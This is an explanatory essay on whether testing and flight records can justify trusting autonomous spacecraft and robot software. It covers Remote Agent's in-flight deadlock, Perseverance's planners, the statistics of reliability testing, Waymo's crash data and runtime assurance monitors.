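Remote Agent was tested in at least 3,400 runs, only 32 of them on the three more realistic testbeds. The engineers accepted this because Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of message with every testbed, so they expected most results to carry over.

Automation made it possible to run large numbers of tests. One tool read a coded description of a scenario, ran the simulator, stopped the test at the right moment and stored the results, so the whole set could run unattended in about a week. Other programs checked the planner's output and compared the commands with the flight rules. People still needed a long time to analyse the results.

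The tests found many problems, but they had gaps. The planner's testers assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took over an hour. One planning failure depended on three quantities, but the automatically generated tests varied only two at a time. The planner might have had to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in the final two-day plan. The engineers identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at or near them. These exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, for which the team prepared a backup procedure. These 88 tests were not purely behavioural, because the engineers used their knowledge of the planner's model to choose the moments.

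As the flight approached, the team also stopped repairing some of the bugs it found, because each repair produced a slightly different program that had not been through the earlier tests. From January 1999 a board of senior staff reviewed each proposed change and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and arrange the mission to avoid triggering it.

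In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues, another group at Ames, examined part of the executive using model checking, in which a computer goes through every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took another week. They found five errors, which the developers acknowledged testing would not have found.

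One of the five concerned a process that watched for inconsistencies. It checked the state of the spacecraft, confirmed that nothing had changed in the meantime, and went to sleep until the next signal. If a change occurred between the confirmation and the sleep, the signal came too early to wake the process, and it missed the problem. Havelund and colleagues suggested placing the confirmation and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt.

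### The deadlock

The team had planned to build confidence in stages. Remote Agent would first spend 12 hours executing a plan made on the ground, without using the engine, and would then run the spacecraft for six days with its own plans. In March 1999 the project cut the six days to two, mainly to keep Deep Space 1 on course for an asteroid encounter in July. On 6 May an unrelated fault put the spacecraft into safe mode, and the recovery took about a week. With little time left, the managers dropped the 12-hour stage. Bernard and colleagues regard that decision as strong evidence of the managers' confidence, although the lack of time clearly contributed too.

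Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. Its planner immediately began backtracking far more often than it had on the ground the day before, which alarmed the developers, who believed the conditions were identical. The spacecraft turned out to have a different file of target asteroids, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem.

The team then used fault injection, feeding the software false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. After repeatedly failing to turn the camera off, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power it would keep using. Remote Agent took its navigation pictures during a period out of contact with Earth and started the ion engine.

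At about seven on Tuesday morning, roughly 20 hours into the experiment, the developers noticed that Remote Agent had not turned the engine back off. The spacecraft was in no danger, and most of Remote Agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the objectives met.

By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The deadlock resulted from a race condition, like Perseverance's reboot, and a missing critical section had made it possible. According to Havelund and colleagues, the error had exactly the same form as the one they had found two years earlier in a different part of the executive. It had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight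 system testbed.

The developers wrote a fix for the bug, prepared a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested both overnight. The managers accepted the scenario but rejected the fix because they thought a known bug that had occurred once in thousands of chances was less risky than a fix tested for one night.

On Friday 21 May, Remote Agent flew again with the bug still in place. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes three simulated faults. The software reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, attributed another fault to a failed sensor rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one was stuck. There was also a real fault when a message about the engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, which left the software with an incorrect record of the engine's state. The error did no harm, and the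 developers never found out what had happened to the message. They had met all their objectives by the end of the day.

### What the flight showed

Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, told JPL that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug, and that its sudden appearance was an example of why they had tested in space. The real spacecraft differed from the engineers' copy of it despite their careful preparation, and in 35 hours of flight Remote Agent ran into a deadlock, a lost message and an unexpected list of asteroids.

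The experiment's own record weakens its support for trusting flight records. It was officially a complete success, yet the software had stopped partway through its job, and people had to notice that the engine was still running, find the error and write a new scenario. Muscettola credited Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible reasons for the bug, but it did not recover from the failure by itself. An agency that counted only objectives would have overlooked this failure, which mattered most for deciding whether to leave such a system alone. An engine that runs on for a few hours is a nuisance in deep space between planets, but it could end the mission during an approach to a planet.

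The deadlock also had little to do with space. It was a rare accident of timing that could have happened on the ground and could just as easily not have happened in flight. Without it, Remote Agent would have had a perfect flight record and the same bug. Only an analysis of the code had found an error of this kind in advance. Bernard and colleagues accepted the point and recommended formal analysis for the parts of the software that would be reused from mission to mission.

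The success did not quickly lead to more authority for onboard software either. *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), the abstract of a talk, calls the experiment a technological success and a "political disaster", and says it is the reason NASA has flown no autonomous mission since. This is one speaker's opinion, and it is too sweeping, since NASA was flying another onboard planner within five years of the experiment. But managers decide how much a record is worth, and one dramatic failure can matter more to them than a list of completed objectives.

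### Earth Observing-1

The next planner, CASPER, flew on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. It was part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that the satellite carried from 2003. The software examined new images on board for signs of events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it found one, CASPER could schedule another picture on a later pass, without waiting for somebody on the ground to notice. NASA introduced the functions gradually, beginning with cloud detection, and then used the software in the satellite's normal operations until the satellite retired in 2017.

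*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how the developers tested CASPER for this satellite and for IPEX, a later and smaller one. The developers ran it with ordinary values, values at the extremes of the expected range and random values, and they varied how the simulated spacecraft and its surroundings responded.

More than a decade of service tests software more thoroughly than Remote Agent's 35 hours did, because a rare timing error has far more chances to appear and the software has to keep working as the hardware ages. The satellite was also a sensible place to start, since it regularly passed within reach of ground stations and a poor decision usually meant a wasted picture. For the same reasons, its record is weak evidence of how the planner would have managed a landing or an engine burn, where a mistake would need correcting before the next pass over a ground station.

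### How far Perseverance has driven itself

On 11 October 2026 Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world. It had covered 45.22 kilometres in about five and a half years, slightly more than the Opportunity rover did in almost 15. According to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026), Perseverance used its onboard navigation software, AutoNav, for about 90% of the distance. Spirit and Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5% of theirs.

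Rovers gained this authority over several missions. Sojourner, the first on Mars, had to stop every 13 centimetres in 1997 to examine the ground ahead. Spirit and Opportunity could go half a metre between stops. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images and can plan its path while driving. Clarksville Online's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready for Extended Journey and Rock Sampling* (2026), a reprinted NASA release, explains that the software looks up to 15 metres ahead and checks the height of the terrain under each wheel separately. Earlier rovers could avoid single obstacles but had trouble with clusters of them.

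The most persuasive part of the record comes from the summer of 2023, when Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. Clarksville Online's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Maximizes Scientific Research on Mars with Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the straight-line route as 520 metres. The rover drove 759 metres, largely because it had to steer around rocks that did not show in the orbital images its planners had used. The crossing took six sols of autonomous driving. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the software, estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more. He had sometimes thought the obstacle courses in JPL's test yard were a little excessive, but he changed his mind after seeing Snowdrift Peak.

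Here the rover handled obstacles that nobody had pointed out to it, in denser terrain than any it had met before. That is good evidence that it can find a way through rocks. The 90% figure is the share of the distance that the rover covered with AutoNav in use, not the share of decisions it made. People still planned each drive, and Kuthunur reported in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* that a language model on Earth chose the waypoints for two drives in December 2025.

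### A planner that first saves energy and then spends it

Perseverance's Onboard Planner, which has run the rover's timetable since 5 October 2023, solves the problem of idle time. Earlier Mars rovers followed a master sequence with fixed times for every activity, nap and heating period. Planners couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they left generous margins, and a rover that finished early usually waited. Parjan and Gaines cite a study of Curiosity in which activities took 28% less time than planned on average.

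With the new system, the team sends a list of activities with their priorities, the periods in which each may happen, and any dependencies, such as photographing the ground only after the drive has finished. One part of the software then schedules the activities in order of priority, giving each a time that fits the battery, the heating and everything already scheduled, without revisiting earlier choices. This may not produce the best possible schedule, but it avoids the long searches that caused so much trouble in Remote Agent's tests.

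Another part, the controller, adjusts the schedule during the day. If a drive is allotted two hours but finishes in 80 minutes, the controller can start the next activity immediately, provided its conditions are met, or let the rover sleep early. If the drive overruns, or a motor is colder than expected and needs more heating, the controller delays what comes next. If an activity is delayed too long, the scheduler gives it a new time. After a large change, such as a failed activity, the scheduler revises the rest of the day. This calculation takes time, so the scheduler does not place new activities in the short period immediately ahead.

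Development began in 2016, and JPL (2025) dates the start of the formal test campaign to October 2021. Perseverance was already on Mars by then, so the testers could convert plans the rover had carried out to the new format and see what the planner did with them. Remote Agent's developers had lacked this advantage. The testers divided 154 requirements among 32 groups of tests, covering areas such as battery limits, failed activities and heating. Their software simulation of the rover ran at six times real time. They changed temperatures and other settings to provoke the behaviour they wanted to see, then searched the results for anything they could not explain. Heating was especially tricky because it can begin while the rover is asleep, and several of the main bugs involved it. For end-to-end tests, they also had a nearly identical rover on Earth.

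After the supervised trials on Mars in the summer of 2023, the team introduced the planner in two releases. The first could save energy by cutting idle time, so that the rover would begin later sols with a fuller battery. If the planner misjudged something in this release, the rover would probably just lose some efficiency. The team wanted experience with the first release before allowing the planner to use the saved energy on the same sol. The second release, expected in spring 2024, was to allow this, for optional activities or longer versions of planned ones.

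### What a 10% gain measures

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) forecast that the rover's planner could reduce energy use by up to 20% and complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer days. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported that the planner had increased the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, and attributed the finding to a paper. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) wrote that idle time had fallen significantly. Less idle time could plausibly explain the gain, since it leaves the rover more time and energy for science. However, Chien and Gaines worked on the planner, so their assessment is not independent.

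The forecast and the result measure different things, so the smaller number does not mean that the planner performed worse than expected. It is unclear what the 10% is a percentage of, because "science productivity" could mean completed observations, rock samples or hours of instrument time. The percentage also needs a baseline, and there is no identical rover on Mars still using the old system for comparison.

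To estimate the planner's benefit, engineers could compare the rover's output before and after October 2023, but the rover has since driven into different terrain with different scientific aims, and other software has changed too. They could instead take the plans that the planner executed and calculate how much would have fitted under the old fixed timetable. That removes the effect of the terrain but depends on a guess about the margins that people would have left. The headline figure alone does not show which comparison was used or how uncertain it is. It is reasonable evidence that the planner is useful, but it does not measure reliability, because a planner could raise output by 10% every year and still have a rare fault that ends the mission.

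### Few missions, and carefully chosen tasks

The most familiar objection to relying on a flight record is that there are so few missions. Ten straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Supporters can reply that a long mission contains thousands of smaller trials, such as the steering decisions in Perseverance's 45 kilometres of driving. But those decisions all come from one rover, mostly in and around one crater, with one team in charge, so they are much better evidence about that rover's drive next week than about a different robot on Europa.

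A more awkward problem is that operators choose the tasks. They send the rover only where they expect it to succeed. Remote Agent's developers went further and arranged its mission to avoid known bugs. This is good engineering, but it means that the success rate applies only to tasks that experienced people considered suitable. If an agency withdrew those people, they would no longer be screening the tasks, and the old success rate would no longer apply. A more informative record would include the tasks that operators refused to give the machine, with their reasons.

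Each success is also evidence only about the conditions that the system met. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had completed 71 flights before the one that ended its mission in January 2024. Long service reduces this problem because the system meets more seasons, faults and kinds of ground, but the record still doesn't show which conditions it hasn't met.

### Granting authority in stages

The best reply to these objections is that, at each stage, the agency has to decide only whether the record justifies the next small step, not how far to trust the system in general. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues set out this approach in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, before Remote Agent flew. They wanted a basic version that operators could use early in a mission and trust with more as the mission went on. Operators could also take back control at any time and at any level of detail, from a broad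 goal down to a single command. Because managers can withdraw authority, they can reasonably grant it on weaker evidence.

Perseverance's operators began with tighter limits on driving and relaxed them over several years as they learned what the rover could do. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, adds that they widened the limits after thousands of simulations, so the flight record was never their only evidence. The record showed where the old limits were slowing the rover, and the simulations gave the team some idea of what would happen beyond them. Newer software also lets the rover work out its own position, which used to require help from Earth after a long drive.

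The method depends on the next step resembling the last one. A rover that has driven 300 metres without review can reasonably try 400. A new version of the software is a bigger step than it looks, because part of the record comes from code that is no longer running. Deep Space 1's managers understood this when they refused the fix for the deadlock. But if they had refused every fix for this reason, they could never have improved the software. A team has to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies after a change, which requires knowing what the change did inside the program.

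Some jobs, such as entering orbit, cannot be divided into small steps. Pell and colleagues describe software that engineers wrote solely for the arrival at Saturn of Cassini, a spacecraft NASA launched in 1997. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup, restart the sequence and calculate how much thrust was still needed. Cassini could not rehearse on an easier target, so its engineers had to trust the recovery software before it had handled a real arrival. The main engine worked when the spacecraft reached Saturn in 2004, so the software still has no record of recovering from a real engine failure.

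## The case that testing alone cannot show enough reliability

Cassini arrived at Saturn only once, and a single success is weak evidence of how often further attempts would succeed. Sceptics of testing ask how many successes would be enough. A few dozen would be enough for some missions, but the most critical software in an airliner would need more than anybody could observe. Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases a space mission resembles.

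### Counting faultless trials

Suppose a system has the same probability *R* of succeeding in every trial, and no trial affects another. Its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is then *R* to the power *n*. To claim a reliability of at least *R*, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a less reliable system would rarely have managed it. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of being misled, *R* to the power *n* must be no more than 0.05. For any level of confidence *C*, the rule is

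*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

At 95% confidence it gives these numbers:

| Reliability claimed | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out. Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed to claim 99% reliability from 299 to 473.

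Space agencies usually have only a few missions from which to judge a system's reliability. Five missions without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the system is at least about 55% reliable, because one that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The system is probably more reliable than that. If every reliability from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of success on the next mission would be about 86%. But someone deciding whether to leave the system unsupervised also needs to know how unreliable it could plausibly be.

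The formula applies only if the trials could have revealed the failure. Remote Agent deadlocked within a day of taking control of the spacecraft, although its developers had run it about 3,000 times without seeing the deadlock. That many clean runs might suggest that the deadlock would occur in fewer than one run in a thousand. But more than 1,600 of the formal test runs had exercised only the planner, so they could not have exposed the bug, which was in the executive.

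### One failure in a billion hours

The most frequently quoted reliability requirement comes from US aviation guidance, which calls for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from an airliner's critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

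Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running ten copies, the most the engineers thought a project could usually afford, would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. These calculations assume a constant chance of failure for each input, and testing would take even longer if that chance varied during the mission.

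Engineers normally repair a program as they test it. They can plot how its failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

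Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and fix the common bugs early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

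Hardware engineers achieve very low failure rates by fitting several copies of a part, on the reasonable assumption that the copies fail independently. Software engineers can do the equivalent by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and an input that is difficult for one version is often difficult for the others. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

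Testing may not reveal shared failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no shared failure. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

### How much the tester has to believe beforehand

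Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian method, which starts with a stated belief about the system, called the prior, and revises it as test results come in. They first considered an observer with no useful opinion about the failure rate. After the system has run for any period without failing, this observer should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. The system would therefore need to run for a billion hours without failure before the observer could give it an even chance of running for a billion more.

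They then considered an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. In one of their examples, that observer must have believed the chance was 46% before seeing any tests. The tests added only four percentage points, so almost all of the observer's confidence came from that earlier belief.

A strong prior would be acceptable if good evidence supported it, such as a long history of excellent software from the same development method. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence existed. Even if all five of a method's previous products succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is only six in seven, assuming it is similar to them.

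None of the four authors denied that extremely reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. They argued that people could confirm such reliability only through a very long period of use. The widely used international standard *IEC 61508* highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest class of software, but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

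### When a thousand runs count as one

Simulating a mission thousands of times does not fully solve the shortage of trials, because the formula applies only to independent trials and simulated runs can share the same error. Suppose a simulator has the wrong value for how fuel sloshes in a lander's tanks, and the controller works with that value but not with the true one. The controller will pass a thousand simulated landings and crash in the real one. Because every run has the same error, the thousand runs amount to a single trial of how the controller handles sloshing fuel, and a thousand more would add no evidence about it.

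If the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the simulator contains an error of this kind, they cannot claim more than 95% reliability. After 2,995 faultless runs, they could say that the failures the simulator can reproduce occur in no more than 0.1% of missions, but the 5% chance of a simulator error would remain.

Software that passes a severe test may also fail a milder one. A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 30, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme. A controller that copes with a weak gust and a strong one may fail in a gust between them. Testers therefore have to vary the conditions widely and match how often each will occur on the mission. Repeating one scenario exactly may produce the same result every time and add no evidence.

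A software update also weakens the earlier evidence, as Deep Space 1's managers recognised when they refused the fix for the deadlock. A repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse. In some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Strictly, a team that changes its software after 299 faultless trials should start counting again from zero. If the team still counts some of the earlier trials because of what it knows about the code, the case for the new version no longer rests on behaviour alone.

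### Missions that need 95%

Airlines fly thousands of aircraft full of passengers, whereas a space agency may fly an uncrewed spacecraft once and accept a real chance of losing it. If the agency is satisfied with 95% reliability, it needs 59 faultless trials of the whole mission. For a ten-year mission, 95% reliability means about one failure in 1.7 million hours, which is nearly 600 times less demanding than the aviation requirement.

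Nobody can fly 59 ten-year test missions before the real one, so most of the trials have to take place in simulation. The software simulation used for Perseverance's planner runs at six times real time. At that speed, one computer would need almost a century to simulate all 59 missions. A hundred computers would need about a year, which is affordable, but adding computers does not make the simulator more accurate.

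The requirement becomes harder to meet if engineers test each part of the mission separately. A spacecraft with ten critical phases needs a reliability of about 99.5% in each to have a 95% chance of surviving them all. Showing that reliability takes 585 faultless trials of every phase.

Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive few inputs, which include some mission software. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission, far more than a system that receives one input a day. If testers could check each of the slower system's responses in a tenth of a second, they could verify even the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 1.3 years. A planner that produces one schedule per sol may be hard to test this quickly, because slow systems usually need more time to compute each answer, and testers also have to determine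 whether the answer is right. They can automatically check that a schedule does not drain the battery, but they can't as easily check that it uses the day sensibly.

### Combining flights with other evidence

Another reply to the sceptics is that a team rarely has only its flights to go on. Suppose it has five faultless flights and 180 faultless simulated missions. A Bayesian calculation can combine the two, but the team must first decide how much a simulated mission is worth. Let each count as a fraction *w* of a real one, and let every reliability be equally likely before any evidence. There is then a 95% probability that the true reliability is above

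0.05^(1 ÷ (180*w* + 5 + 1))

Leaving out the 5 gives the limit before the flights. The result depends heavily on *w*:

| Value of a simulated mission | Lower limit before the flights | Lower limit after five faultless flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 61% |
| 1/100 of a real mission | 34% | 68% |
| 1/10 of a real mission | 85% | 88% |
| The same as a real mission | 98% | 98% |

Without simulations, the limit is 61% rather than the 55% from the earlier formula, because treating all reliabilities as equally likely has the same effect as adding one success. If each simulation counts as one-tenth of a flight, the actual flights hardly change the result, and most of the confidence comes from the simulations and the decision to give them that much weight.

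The main dispute is therefore over the choice of *w*. A team could base it on how well the simulator had predicted earlier flights, and a reviewer who disagreed could put in a different number and see the effect. This is better than a vague statement that the team has considered all the evidence. But applying the formula mechanically is dangerous. With *w* at 1/100, a team that ran 18,000 simulated missions instead of 180 would get the same 98% limit as if it had flown 180 real ones. An error shared by every simulated run would remain, so the team also needs to cap the total credit it gives to one simulator.

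### Making rare failures happen more often

Testers can also avoid long waits by deliberately causing rare events and then correcting for how often they did so, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a thruster sticks in one mission out of 1,000, and the controller loses the spacecraft in 20% of those cases. The fault then causes one loss per 5,000 missions, so a tester would have to simulate about 100,000 ordinary missions to see 20 such losses.

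Instead, the tester uses fault injection to make the thruster stick in half of 200 runs. The controller fails in about 20 of the 100 runs with the fault. Since the fault occurs 500 times as often as it normally would, the tester counts each of these failures as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is 20 ÷ 500 ÷ 200, or 0.0002. This is again one loss in 5,000, but it took 200 runs instead of 100,000.

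The estimate is accurate to within roughly 40%, provided the thruster sticks once in 1,000 missions. If it actually sticks once in 100, losses will be ten times as frequent as estimated. Engineers often have good data on valves and thrusters that have flown many times, but they may have none for a new sensor or an unfamiliar kind of terrain. The method also helps only with events that testers know how to cause, so it does not search for failures that nobody has listed.

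### Telling two controllers apart

Robotics laboratories often need to know which of two controllers is better, whether or not either is good enough for a mission. Testing this on physical robots is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. The numbers below come from a standard calculation with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

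| True success rates | Approximate trials of each controller |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

A laboratory that runs 20 trials of each controller has well under a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. A proper comparison of the two would take about 67 hours of robot time at ten minutes per trial. The last row is more relevant to a mission, where the choice is likely to be between two controllers that both work nearly all the time. The same numbers apply to Young's Fly-Off if its organisers want to know whether the machine is really better than the human operators.

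Testers can compare two controllers in fewer trials by giving both the same starting conditions, so that a difficult arrangement of objects does not count against only one of them. They can also stop early when one controller is clearly ahead, provided they set the stopping rule in advance and it accounts for repeated checks. If they instead run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first significant result, they will often find a difference between two identical controllers.

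### Driverless cars, from forecast to record

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance for researchers to estimate how often they crash and injure people, which is not yet possible for any space robot. They also allow a check on a well-known sceptical forecast. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the rates for American drivers in 2013:

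| What the cars have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if they have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

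The first row comes from the failure-free formula, with each mile as a trial. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. These estimates are low because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, even though people fail to report many crashes and the death rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

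Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of that study. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the 275 million miles in the first row, but that row applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit and killed by another vehicle. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the whole distance. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have about a one in five chance of recording at most one death, so there are too few deaths to settle whether Waymo's cars are safer. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough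 miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 actual crashes, enough to estimate the cars' rate of injury crashes to within about 15% either way. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the company reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies only about three actual crashes. With so few, the true rate could be nearly three times the observed rate, though still well below the human rate.

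Waymo compiled these figures itself, but an independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would probably have reported them to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

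The results for individual cities are less certain because splitting 64 crashes among four cities leaves few in each. ConsumerAffairs (2026) lists crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. A company planning to enter a fifth city could not be sure which of these results to expect.

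The comparison with human drivers also has weaknesses. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human figures by about 47% to allow for them, so its results depend partly on that correction. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison leaves out motorways, does not adjust for the time of day, and covers areas with practically no snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, so some of the advantage may come from the equipment rather than the driving software. The data also combine several years of changing software, going back to 2019.

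In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles, nearly all on other kinds of road, and that record had not shown they were ready for motorways. Waymo could build the record only because authorities let the cars carry passengers before anyone had enough miles to prove them safe. Kalra and Paddock had expected this, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators could change as they learned more. A space agency can similarly give a rover more authority in stages, but it has one rover to learn from, while Waymo has about 4,000 cars.

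### Asking less of the software

Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the whole system so that its safety does not depend on an unprovable claim about one complex program. They cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing even that rate at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Any further protection the plant needed had to come from separate mechanisms. A small monitor with a single function is easier to test and analyse than the program it checks, and Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping such monitors as independent of the main control system as possible.

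## The case for limits and checks built into the system

Littlewood and Strigini's advice about monitors leads to the fourth view of what tests can show. Engineers who hold it agree that an agency must watch an autonomous system at work before relying on it, but they don't expect even a long run of successes to be enough evidence. They also want to know how the system works inside, to prove what they can about its simpler parts, and to add mechanisms that stop its mistakes from destroying the spacecraft.

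### The trust gap

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" that holds back AI on spacecraft. Engineers have not tested these systems enough to trust them, and managers do not allow the necessary test flights because they do not trust the systems either.

In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a paper from the years after Remote Agent, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues point out that software for complicated decisions is hard to inspect. It also tends to be either a research product, which is unlikely to be good enough for flight, or software written specially for the mission and never used before. A new system lacks a long history of use, which Freed and colleagues thought was perhaps the best single source of trust.

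One option is to limit the damage a test can do. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate processor carried on an experimental drone. If the drone crosses a boundary or gets too close to another aircraft, the processor takes control of the autopilot from the AI and issues its own commands. The test director sets the limits beforehand and decides whether the test can resume. In *LeLaR* (2025), the developers also tightened the satellite controller's safety limits after deployment, before they let a neural network turn the satellite for the first time. That test took place on 30 October 2025 and lasted about nine minutes, while the satellite was passing over its ground station.

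Operators can also withhold the risky part of a job. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AEGIS, a program that plans science observations for a rover. Its operators let it do more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to carry out an observation. Two satellites could similarly rehearse a close approach while 50 kilometres apart, with their software treating the distance as one kilometre.

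### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 5,200 metres to below 2,400 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 900 metres above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the incident to introduce runtime assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The F-16's main controller was a person, but the same kind of system can monitor and override a neural network.

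The guard sits between the controller and the engines, wheels or control surfaces. Many times a second, it goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the state of the vehicle and the command that the controller has just issued.
2. It predicts whether the vehicle could still avoid breaking a limit if the command went through.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged. If not, it either switches to a backup controller or alters the command just enough to keep the vehicle safe.
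4. After switching, it decides when to hand control back. Auto GCAS holds on until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

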